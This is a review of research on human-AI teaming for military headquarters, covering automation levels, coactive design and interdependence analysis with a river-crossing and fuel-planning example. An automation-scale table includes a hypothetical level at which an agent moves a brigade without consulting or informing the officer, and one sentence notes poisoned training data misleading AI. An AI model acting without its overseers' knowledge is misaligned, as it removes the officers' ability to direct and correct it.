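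A further 505 students read about an AI that the researchers called either a "tool" or a "teammate". "Teammate" made the AI seem more of an agent, which in turn raised its perceived usefulness (by 0.10), its perceived ease of interaction (0.09) and the students' intention to interact with it (0.13). But with perceived agency and experience held constant, the label lowered those ratings by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.35. The researchers suggest that the word may also make people feel threatened, though they did not test this. Nobody in the two experiments worked with an actual AI, and the experiments measured acceptance, not whether an officer could find the error in a plan.

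Wiles and colleagues measured checking by giving 813 of the managers in their study 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and the rest that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The drafts were the same in all three groups.

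On average, the labels had no detectable effect. A difference appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts (23 per cent of those surveyed). In that group, the "AI employee" label lowered accuracy in finding errors from 0.44 to about 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised requests for further review from 50 to 72 per cent. Managers also assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The human label did not produce this pattern, so the managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 as they would a subordinate.

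Popular accounts have made the result sound more general. The Boston Consulting Group's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that the number of errors found fell by 18 per cent but does not mention the subgroup. ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), a reposted magazine article, uses the same figure to warn managers in general. If 23 per cent of those in the experiment also came from firms with AI on their organisation charts, there were only about 60 such managers under each label, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An army should still take the subgroup seriously, because a headquarters that formally assigns an agent to a staff cell gives it the kind of official place that seems to make the label matter.

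### Replies, and what survives without the word

One reply is that "teammate" describes a function and doesn't imply a mind, which is how the National Academies use "team". Hughes and Habli warn that a loose enough reading could find interdependence in a calculator or an automatic light. But an agent, unlike either of these, changes its part of the work when a partner runs into trouble, for example by replanning around a bridge that the planner has ruled out.

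*Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that defenders of AI teammates often cite search-and-rescue teams, in which dogs work without human mental abilities. The example shows that a teammate need not think like a person, but it is weaker support for counting software as a teammate. A dog can be afraid, get hurt and become attached to its handler, so it comes closer to commitment than an AI agent does.

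For a designer, the best reply is that the joint requirement exists whatever anyone calls the machine. Even if an army bans "teammate" from its manuals, only the planner knows that the bridge is too weak, and the agent still needs that information. An officer using a supertool map also has to see how much weight the software assumed the bridge could carry. Most of Johnson and Bradshaw's account therefore still applies, including the skeletal plan, the difference between required and optional interdependence, and the need for the parties to observe, predict and direct each other. Their argument that such support is worth having even when nothing goes wrong also still applies.

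Without a shared intention, a person and an agent cannot be said to be a team in the same sense as two people. A shared intention also explains why team members help each other unasked. A committed intelligence officer tells the supply cell about a flooded road because the operation matters to both of them. An agent will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to, so designers have to anticipate much of the help that people would offer unasked.

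### Sidekicks and handlers

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) propose a role between tool and teammate, the sidekick, modeled on fictional helpers such as Batman's butler Alfred. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the user's own work easier. It learns the user's preferences, anticipates needs and stays discreet. They turn this idea into six design principles, among them that the machine should fit the user's way of working, know its limits and prefer simplicity to cleverness.

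Bruni and colleagues applied the principles to three military prototypes. ALFRED finds and summarises documents for Army intelligence analysts, CHEWBACCA shows instructions to Navy aircraft mechanics through augmented-reality glasses, and MAVERICK helps missile-defence analysts explore the output of simulations. The paper does not compare these designs with ones based on another metaphor, and it covers only one person working with one machine. "Sidekick" is also a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of the three researchers worked.

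The metaphor gives designers more guidance than "teammate", but it covers the machine's duties to the user more fully than the user's duties in return. The sidekicks do collect feedback, though mainly to improve. A planning agent also needs the officer to mention the weak bridge today, and it sometimes has to interrupt, which a discreet butler would avoid.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) compares AI systems to military working dogs and proposes that soldiers should see themselves as "handlers" of these systems, not users. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that soldiers can likewise base their trust in an AI system on familiarity, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

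Handlers would therefore join the system during its training, see the data and its mistakes, and try to make it fail. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to judge whether using it was lawful and stop if it was not. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong. Wood holds the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for what the dog does once its muzzle is off.

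Wood also describes where the comparison fails. One fault can spread through a network to many machines at once, whereas a frightened dog is a single problem. Poisoned training data can mislead an AI system, and the warning signs differ from those of fear or frenzy in an animal. Soldiers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. A possible remedy is to train the handler with the program and install the program in a vehicle only before deployment, so that the vehicle can be lost without losing the program.

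Wood's most debatable claim concerns what handlers should believe. He says that AI systems are not agents, "at least, not yet", but also that "handlers should view them as such". He means that handlers should treat the system as a partner that may act unexpectedly, because using it like a hammer is risky. The two statements are compatible if handlers can treat the system as a partner without believing that it is an agent, but it is uncertain whether soldiers can do this. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because giving AI an official role led some managers to blame it more and check it less. Wood's handlers would know from the start that they are responsible, which might prevent this, but nobody has tested the handler label in the same way.

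The proposal suits a drone unit better than a planning staff. An officer who uses a commercial language model was not present when the company trained it, and the company may replace the model with a new version next month. The officer can still try to make the model fail before relying on it, which is probably the most useful of Wood's recommendations for a headquarters.

### What researchers have studied as human-AI teams

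Disagreement over the word "team" also makes the experimental evidence harder to interpret. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for research on "human-AI teams" up to April 2025, and narrowed 552 results to 53 papers containing 54 experiments. They classified each experiment with categories from the psychology of human teams, such as how members depend on each other, whether they can swap roles and who leads. They then grouped experiments that matched on these features and on the pattern of communication into types, five of which had at least three experiments.

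| Type | Members | How they work | Leadership | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person and one AI, different roles | In sequence | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more, different roles | All together | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI, different roles | Back and forth | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI, same role | Back and forth | Shared | 4 |
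| Group equanimity | Three or more, same role | All together | Shared | 3 |

In a typical assistant experiment, an AI suggests what a picture shows and a person makes the final decision. A third of the experiments had this form. Qadri and colleagues put the share at nearly half, which is closer to another of Hughes and Habli's figures. If a group counted as a team only when its AI had unique abilities and people perceived it as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments (46 per cent) would not qualify. These are the experiments with assistants, which are hard to tell from tools, and the two types in which people and AI have the same role.

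Johnson and Bradshaw's approach would exclude fewer experiments. When an AI assistant advises a person who could do the task alone, the interdependence is optional, but the person still needs to know when the advice is likely to be wrong to use it well. Such experiments provide little evidence about joint work in which the AI also has to adapt to the person. Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one type of experiment may not hold for another.

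One researcher did all the coding for their classification, and the search may have missed work on "human-autonomy teaming", a term that military researchers often use. The gaps in the experiments still matter for command teams. A planner and an agent who revise a plan together, with the planner in charge, most resemble the forced-dependency type, which only six of the 54 experiments covered. None of the 54 put the leader outside the team, as when a commander judges plans that a staff cell has prepared, and none combined several people with several AI systems.

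## Autonomy, levels of automation and their effect on the team

Engineers were deciding how much of a job to give a machine long before anyone called it a teammate. They usually ranked systems by how the task was divided between the machine and the person. Johnson and Bradshaw think this ranking hides the work the two do together, and they cite experiments from 1999 to 2014 in which more automation brought new problems. The problems are real, at least in the laboratory, but it is less certain that neglecting interdependence causes them.

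### Scales of automation

In 1978 MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on controlling undersea robots remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworded the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table applies seven of the levels to an AI agent that plans a river crossing.

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
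|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer plans the crossing by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists every usable crossing site |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends the northern bridge |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The agent sends the orders once the officer agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The agent sends the orders after ten minutes unless the officer stops it |
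| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The agent sends the orders and reports that it has done so |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent moves the brigade without consulting or telling the officer |

Many systems do not fit at a single point on this scale because they automate some parts of a job much more than others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets a level of automation for each stage. For example, an agent might collect drone images and, without any help, estimate when an enemy column will arrive. The same agent might only suggest a crossing site for the officer to accept or reject, and have no power to send orders. Researchers summarise these levels as the "degree of automation", which rises when the machine takes on a later stage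 or does more within a stage.

The model also gives designers criteria for choosing a level of automation. They should first consider how the level would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, then how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so it is unfair to accuse them of ignoring the people.

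### Changing the level during the work

A fixed level of automation may suit a quiet period but fail during an attack. Adjustable autonomy lets tasks shift between person and machine during the work. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied such shifts as a way to manage an operator's workload. They also studied intermediate levels of automation, which are meant to keep the operator involved. In a headquarters, an agent might take over the fuel schedule when the supply officer is overloaded and return it when the workload drops.

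According to *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, both methods often reassign whole tasks, so either the human or the robot does task A, and they may swap later. But the two have to work together to make the swap. For example, when a supply officer takes the schedule back from an agent, the officer has to know which trucks the agent has committed to which battalion, and the agent has to stop committing trucks.

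Johnson and Vera place levels of automation and adjustable autonomy in a larger framework, which covers what team members know, what they can do, how they decide what to do and how they divide the work. Both ideas concern the division of work. Levels describe the choices engineers have when they design the system, and adjustable autonomy describes changes made while it runs. On this view, neither idea is wrong, but a designer who considers only these two leaves out most of what makes a team function.

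### The argument that interdependence should shape autonomy

The person or the machine plans alone only at the two ends of the automation scale. At every level in between, each does something that affects the other, so a designer who picks an intermediate level is designing joint work.

The level of automation specifies who does what, but not what the people and agents must be able to see, predict or direct while they do it. Suppose two agents both work at level 6 and give the officer ten minutes to object to a plan. One shows the weight it assumes a bridge can bear, and lets the officer choose a different bridge while keeping the rest of the plan. The other shows a countdown and a "Cancel" button. An officer who knows that the bridge is weak can repair the first agent's plan but can only reject the second's. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient"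 as a model for designing complex human-machine teams, mainly because the levels leave out relationships of this kind.

Giving the machine more of the task can also deprive people of knowledge they relied on. An officer who works out routes by hand learns which roads are narrow and which battalion has the slowest vehicles. If an agent finds the routes, the officer no longer learns this, and the designer has to provide the knowledge another way. Johnson and colleagues use "opacity" to mean that team members cannot keep track of each other's state and actions well enough to work together, and even a completely reliable machine can be opaque in this sense.

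Johnson and Vera support the argument with the "autonomy paradox", a term from an earlier report. The US Department of Defense invested in autonomy to save money, but its operating costs rose because the new systems could need more people, training and expertise. They add that more advanced airliners usually require longer training than the models they replaced. Such cases show that automation does not reliably save labour, but they don't establish why, since costs can also rise when a force finds more uses for its new machines.

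From these points Johnson and colleagues conclude that engineers should work out what people and machines will need from each other, and let that interdependence determine what the machine does alone. In 2010 they contrasted this with "autonomy-centered" approaches, which focus on control and on allocating tasks. Johnson and colleagues assume that people work in parallel with autonomous systems and that plans stay "incremental, subject to negotiation, and forever tentative", which is a good description of how a staff works.

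The argument so far shows that choosing a level of automation is not enough, but it does not rule out choosing the level first and adding support for teamwork afterwards. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) argue in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* that the capabilities for joint work interact with a machine's algorithms "at a deep level", so designers have to include them from the start. This is true of some capabilities. If a planner can only compute a complete timetable in one pass, for example, nobody can make it accept a new bridge halfway through without rebuilding the planner. It is less true of others, since the owner of an agent based on a language model can tell it in a sentence to list its assumptions about bridges with every plan. The case for putting interdependence first is therefore strongest where people must redirect the machine while it is working.

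### Experiments on the level of automation

Kaber and Endsley, two of the researchers most closely associated with levels of automation, were also among the first to worry about automating too much. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), they describe people who monitor a system, or who only accept or reject a computer's actions, as "out of the loop", and propose intermediate levels as a remedy. By their account, an officer who only approves an agent's plans at level 5 is out of the loop.

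In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested different levels of automation with 30 people on a simulated control task. They split four functions between person and computer in different ways: watching the displays, generating options, selecting an option and carrying it out. The automation failed several times during the task. While it worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen option. After a failure, people who had played no part in carrying out the options recovered less well.

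Performance also dropped when the person and the computer generated options together, compared with either doing so alone. This suggests a problem with having planners and AI agents draft courses of action jointly. However, the finding may not hold for current agents, because the computer in the experiment could not discuss an option or give a reason for it.

Johnson and Bradshaw also cite two experiments with simulated robots. In 2000, Kaber and colleagues studied how people operated a remote-controlled robot. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (Li, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined control of a robotic arm in routine scenarios and in ones where something went wrong.

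The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse, as did performance after the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. In a headquarters, this would be the change from an agent that estimates when the enemy will reach a river to one that recommends where to cross.

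Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear plant control rooms, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of its 18 experiments included participants who were not students. They list those four alongside their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of the five experiments, worsened in one and showed no consistent change in three. Their own operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

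Only one of the five studies, on air traffic controllers, measured how well people did the main task after they had to take it back from the machine, and it found no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so this is little evidence either for rejecting the trade-off or for applying it to experienced staff officers.

Recent writing still relies on the older results. Johnson (2025), in a paper on industrial workplaces, cites the meta-analysis for the trade-off but does not retest it. The automation in the 1999 to 2014 experiments did narrow tasks and, unlike current agents, could not answer questions about its choices. But greater reliability may not remove the problem. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which a more reliable and robust system leaves its operators less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. If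 that is right, an agent that fails once a year is harder to supervise than one that fails every day.

### An agent that made no mistakes

Johnson and colleagues tested in a 2012 experiment whether autonomy could cause problems even if the machine never failed. Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent remembered everything it had seen, carried out every task efficiently and reported when it had finished, but shared no other information.

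Every student played once at each of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the student directed each step, such as going to a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some steps into single commands. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a certain colour, and the agent chose where to search. At the highest, the student told the agent once to achieve the goal, and it decided everything else.

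More autonomy made the agent less demanding to manage, as shown by the students' rankings and the number of commands. It also made the students less aware of what the agent was doing and would do next. At the highest level, the agent got in the student's way at doors far more often, and the two wasted time holding blocks of the same colour, which hardly happened at the other levels. The players lost ten blocks in all, five at the highest level and three at the lowest. When asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent of the students chose the third level and 17 per cent the highest.

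Average completion times improved up to the third level and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that the highest level was not the fastest for 83 per cent of the students. If the four levels did not differ in speed, one would expect 75 per cent. In a group of 24, the gap is two people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore shows that coordination got worse at the highest level, but not that the team as a whole became slower.

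At the third level, a student had to tell the agent which colour of block to fetch. Giving these commands was a burden, but it also meant the student knew what the agent was doing. Once the agent chose the colours itself, the student no longer had that information and nothing replaced it, so coordination was lost. A staff could lose track of its own plan in the same way if an agent took over the tasks through which officers used to keep each other informed.

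The researchers did not test a highly autonomous agent that announced which block it would fetch, so the experiment cannot show whether support for teamwork would have solved the problem or whether the students would still have liked the third level best.

### Other explanations for the same results

Interdependence is one of several explanations for what the experiments found. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, writes that operators lose track of an automated system because they stop watching closely, out of boredom or trust in the machine, because the system gives them different or less feedback, or because they passively receive information they used to act on. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, adds loss of practice. Drivers who leave easy corrections to the car practice less,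 so their skills may fail them when the car hands back control in a difficult situation.

The loss of feedback is close to what Johnson and colleagues mean by opacity. The other explanations differ because a person can have all the necessary information on a screen and still not look at it, or look at it and no longer know what to do. They also fit some of the results well. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) used a simulated weapon-release task to compare full automation with an arrangement in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. An attention theorist would say that having something to do kept them alert, while Johnson and Bradshaw could say that releasing the weapon made the work a joint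 activity.

The rival explanations fit the block experiment worst. The students had no time to lose a skill in one short game, and they never had to take over from the agent because it never failed. Inattention can't explain much either, because the students had no view of the agent to neglect. The best explanation for this experiment is that missing information led to poor coordination. But this does not show that missing information also explains why people recovered badly from failures in 1999, when the task and the problem were different.

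A more general weakness of the interdependence framework is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a person and a computer generate options badly together, a researcher can say the designers gave them too little support, and if they do it well, that the support was adequate. To test the framework, researchers would have to measure the support before they see the result and use it to predict which teams will do badly.

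An experiment could test whether officers recover poorly from an agent's errors because they lack information or because they have lost skill, by varying support and practice independently. Suppose 160 officers plan river crossings over several weeks with an agent that makes every choice. Half of them have a display showing what the agent is doing and what it intends to do next, and the other half see only finished plans. Within each half, some officers also plan one crossing a week by hand. Then the agent wrongly assumes that a weak bridge can carry tanks. If missing information is the cause of poor recovery, the display should help even officers without practice. If lost skill is the cause, weekly planning should help and the display should make little difference. Eye tracking would show whether officers had stopped looking at the display, which is a third possible cause. Researchers would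 need a separate test of letting officers redirect the agent, because redirecting it also keeps them busy and alert.

### The defence of levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue in which Kaber defended levels of automation and other researchers responded. Kaber admitted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still wanted to keep levels because they are convenient and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He called for more detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level. In the same issue, Johnson and colleagues proposed designing automation around its interaction with people.

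Endsley also defended levels of automation, but as part of a larger model. According to Kaber's summary of the issue, she argued that designers also need to consider other factors, such as the interface and how people interact with the automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, proposed answering some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the stages-and-levels model and elaborating others. One advantage of that model is its testable prediction that more automation will help in routine work and hurt after a failure. Johnson and colleagues' framework does not yet offer a prediction as easy to test.

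Endsley and Johnson disagree less than the titles of the articles suggest. Both accept that a level of automation does not determine a good design, but they disagree about whether levels are a useful place to start. Some practitioners have found that they are not. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that began with strict definitions of levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit an ordered scale. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. But Jamieson and Skraaning also warn that fixing on any one idea, including teamwork or trust, would again narrow what designers consider.

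Kaber later proposed that designers use levels of automation at the start of a project to work out which divisions of labour are feasible, then Johnson's approach for detailed design and prototype tests. This is sensible for a machine whose tasks are easy to separate, but in a headquarters it risks overlooking how tasks depend on each other. For example, a project team might decide early on that the agent will choose all routes, then discover in testing that the supply officers used to learn about bad roads by choosing routes themselves. By then the staff may have lost those posts, and the software may not let an officer step in. The team would do better to ask what the officers learn from the task before assigning it to the agent.

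Levels of automation still have one use that an analysis of interdependence does not replace, which is to let a commander see quickly whether an agent needs approval to send an order. At level 5, an order goes out only if an officer approves it, while at level 6 it can go out if nobody objects in time. The level does not show whether the officer understood the order.

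## Designing for observability, predictability and directability

An officer can approve an order drafted by an AI agent without understanding it. To understand it, the officer must see what the agent based it on and have a fair idea of what the agent will do next. To improve it, the officer must be able to change one part without discarding the rest. *Coactive Design*, the 2014 paper by Johnson and colleagues, calls the properties that meet these needs observability, predictability and directability. Its method, interdependence analysis, helps a designer identify who needs each property from whom.

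### The three kinds of support

Searching a building shows what each property involves. The Marine Corps Association's *Interdependence* describes a squad that sends its fire teams, small groups of Marines, into a house without coordinating them. Each team goes from room to room without knowing which rooms the others have cleared. In a coordinated squad, the Marines know how far the others have got. The article's aim is to bring unmanned systems into this kind of work, so suppose that a small robot searches the ground floor while Marines search upstairs.

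Observability is how clearly others can see a team member's status and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. A robot searching a building is observable if the Marines upstairs can tell which rooms it has searched and whether its camera still works. The robot also has to be able to observe the Marines. They might chalk a door to show that the room behind it is clear, but this only helps the robot if it can recognise the mark.

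Predictability is how well others can tell what a team member intends and will do next. If the robot always finishes a room before crossing the hall, the Marines can plan their way downstairs around it. The robot also has to take account of what the Marines are about to do, or it may block the stairs as they come down. Predictability can come from a prior agreement, such as a rule to search clockwise, or from a simple signal, such as a light that indicates the next door.

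Directability is the extent to which others can direct or influence a party. A Marine directs the robot by sending it to the cellar, and the robot directs the Marines by warning them of a wire across the kitchen door. Johnson and colleagues count suggestions and warnings as direction, along with commands, so the robot needs no authority over the Marines to direct them. In their ten challenges of 2004, Klein and colleagues required only that people be able to direct agents. *Coactive Design* added that agents should also be able to direct people.

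Observability, predictability and directability can conflict. A robot that obeys every Marine immediately is highly directable, but the Marines who did not give the latest order can no longer predict where it will be. Status reports also take attention. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to provide only as much support as their chosen relationships need.

The same paper finds all three problems in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to resolve problems. They did not always know why it had made a decision, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

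### How they relate to situation awareness

Endsley's widely used account divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Observability supports perception and understanding, and predictability supports projection. For example, an officer who sees a fuel figure has perceived a fact, and seeing the stocks and consumption rates behind it lets the officer understand that the plan leaves no reserve.

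Directability has no corresponding level of situation awareness, because situation awareness is knowledge, and a person can know exactly what is going wrong without being able to stop it. Directing a machine can still improve awareness indirectly, for instance when a pilot turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck.

The comparison is useful to engineers because they can build and inspect a display, whereas they can only estimate what an officer is aware of. But a good display does not guarantee awareness, because officers may stop looking at it.

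Research on situation awareness has mostly concerned the human operator, whereas *Coactive Design* treats the needs of people and machines symmetrically. *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School study, gives an example of what a machine needs to know in its analysis of a crewed aircraft that launches a drone in flight. If the drone finds signs of a target that threatens the aircraft, it should notify the crew immediately. If the target is a low priority and the crew is busy, it should wait and keep looking. The drone can do this only if it has some way of observing the crew.

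### Interdependence analysis step by step

The designer starts by breaking the work into tasks and subtasks, then lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing an object, knowing a fact or making a decision. Engineers did this long before 2014. Johnson and colleagues added the columns that follow, which list the possible ways for the team to do the work.

In each arrangement, one party is the performer and the others are possible helpers. One person and one machine have two possible arrangements, since either can be the performer. The designer rates every party on every capacity, using four colours whose meaning depends on whether the party is the performer or a helper.

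| Colour | Rating of the performer | Rating of the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

For example, if a load weighs more than the 50 pounds a robot can lift, the robot is orange as the performer, and a person who can take the rest of the weight is orange as the helper. A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow, and so is a person who can point the mug out. The scheme is easy to misread because red indicates a problem with a performer but only means that a helper cannot assist, which is harmless if the performer is green.

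The designer then reads across the rows to find workable arrangements. Interdependence is required for an orange performer, which needs an orange helper. If there is none, the team has to change the plan or acquire the capacity. Interdependence is optional for a yellow performer, which can manage alone, but a helper who catches mistakes would make the result more reliable. If both parties can do the work, the designer can support both arrangements and keep one in reserve.

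For each relationship worth supporting, the designer asks what the parties must see, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral research. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help, but only after seeing the obstacle (observability). The person's answer had to change what the robot did (directability), and the robot had to ask reliably before going on (predictability). Fong used a handheld computer to show the person a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

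A designer could meet the same requirements in other ways, and some mechanisms serve several relationships. For instance, a regular progress report lets one teammate see how far the work has got and another see that it is finished. Each new mechanism can also disturb relationships that were working, so the designer has to recheck the table after every important change.

The analysis sometimes favours giving a task to the person or the machine alone. In the 2013 contest for simulated disaster robots, the organisers delayed the link between operator and robot by at least half a second. No operator could help a robot keep its balance with that delay, so the team of Johnson and colleagues worked hard to make theirs walk reliably by itself. They did not write software to recognise a hose, because the operator could do that easily.

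### A worked example

Suppose a brigade has 120,000 litres of fuel and has to reach a town by dawn with at least 20,000 litres left. The commander's written intent also includes keeping the goodwill of the local people. An AI agent has drafted two courses of action. The northern route needs 95,000 litres, which leaves 25,000, but it takes the tanks through a village at night. The southern route avoids the village but needs 110,000 litres, which leaves only 10,000.

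A planner and the agent have to check both plans against the fuel limit and the intent. A designer might rate them as follows.

| Required capacity | Agent performs | Planner helps | Planner performs | Agent helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the current fuel stocks and road conditions | Yellow: its data may be hours old | Yellow: hears of changes by radio | Yellow: misses some reports | Yellow: searches all the reports |
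| Calculate the fuel each route needs | Green | Red: has nothing to add | Yellow: sometimes makes slips | Yellow: checks the sums |
| Judge whether a plan serves the commander's intent | Yellow: usually reads the written intent correctly | Yellow: heard the commander explain it | Green | Green: finds the relevant passages quickly |

The agent can lead on all three rows if the planner helps with the first and last. If the designer chooses this arrangement, the agent and planner need the following from each other.

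| | What the planner needs | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| To see | The age of each fuel figure, and the reason for each judgement about intent | New reports on fuel and roads, and what the commander said aloud |
| To predict | That the agent will ask before it drops a plan over a doubtful point of intent | When the planner is likely to answer |
| To direct | A way to correct one figure or overrule one judgement and keep the rest | A way to put a question where the planner will notice it |

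In this case, the agent reports that the southern route breaks the fuel limit and asks whether the northern route is acceptable, given the village. The planner has just heard that a convoy will bring another 15,000 litres before the brigade sets off, and enters the figure. The southern route now leaves 25,000 litres, so it meets the fuel limit as well as the intent. Without a way to enter the figure, the planner would have had to choose between a plan that ran short of fuel and one that sent tanks through the village.

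If tests show that the agent cannot judge intent at all, its rating in the last row falls from yellow to red, and the planner has to take over that judgement. The agent still calculates the fuel, so the division of labour changes only in that row, but most of the row's requirements change with it.

The planner now needs to see the facts for judging whether a plan serves the commander's intent, such as how many vehicles would pass through the village and at what hour. It no longer needs the agent's reasons, because the agent should not be making that judgement. The planner also has to see every plan that meets the fuel limit, since the agent can no longer reject one for defeating the commander's purpose. The planner must be able to predict that the agent will always stop after the fuel check and wait. To direct the agent, the planner has to turn the intent into limits that software can apply,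 for example by forbidding routes within a kilometre of any village.

This arrangement takes more of the planner's time. If the agent produces ten plans and each needs four minutes of thought, the planner spends forty minutes on them, compared with eight when the agent could judge intent and referred only two doubtful cases. The planner may also forget to write down a limit that seemed obvious. A designer who only changed the row's label from "agent" to "planner" would miss both problems.

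### Three ways to get it wrong

Three common mistakes in this kind of design are called "breaking what is working", "black box help" and "the incomplete solution". The hose task in the 2013 contest illustrates all three.

Breaking what is working means automating part of a job in a way that removes a useful contribution people were already making. Johnson and colleagues tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the playback gave the operator, who had been checking it, no opportunity to do so. After "many frustrating failures", the team decided the approach was too brittle.

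Black box help is assistance that people cannot see into, anticipate or adjust. The recorded script was a black box because the operator could start it but had no part in what followed. A planning agent gives the same kind of help if it reports that the southern route is impossible without showing any figures. The answer may be correct for the fuel in the agent's data, but the planner cannot see that it depends on fuel and so has no reason to mention the convoy.

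In an incomplete solution, the designer supplies only some of the necessary support. The team's next version of the script ran one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. This made the design observable and predictable, but not directable. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming, but could only respond by abandoning the script and recording a new one.

The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In five attempts at the hose task, the team ran 50 scripts, and only half finished without the operator stepping in. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time. A designer who looked only at the 16 per cent failure rate might have abandoned the scripts, although they worked well as part of a team.

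### Military applications

Students at the Naval Postgraduate School, most of them serving officers, have done much of the military work with this method. Several wrote theses for Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), a research programme of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. The programme aims to give small units a team of air and ground robots that gather information and work with the Marines.

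Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, used interdependence analysis to turn the programme's early concept into design requirements. Matthew Johnson's success in robotics contests had contributed a good deal to the laboratory's interest. Zach arranged the tables by the six steps Marines learn for preparing a mission, which start with initial planning, continue through reconnaissance, and end with issuing the order and supervising what follows. For the step of completing the plan, he analysed six possible teams: Marines alone, an air vehicle alone, a ground vehicle alone, Marines with either vehicle, and all of them together.

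Of the military studies, this one comes closest to the work of a headquarters staff, since much of it concerns preparing a plan. Zach found that the tables' main benefits were helping the designers identify other ways for the team to do a task if the usual way failed, and helping them decide where to spend limited time and money. He suggests further research on topics including authority among machines and protection of the robots' emissions. Emissions are a serious problem for observability in war, because a robot that keeps its teammates informed by radio may also reveal its position to the enemy.

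Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, applied the method to a four-man fire team that meets the enemy while working with robots. They built a decision tree from Marine Corps doctrine. The team first has to recognise whether it has walked into an ambush, run into an enemy unit by chance or seen the enemy from a distance. It then attacks, breaks contact or takes cover. They analysed both the decisions and the movements that carry them out, down to how team members rush forward in turn.

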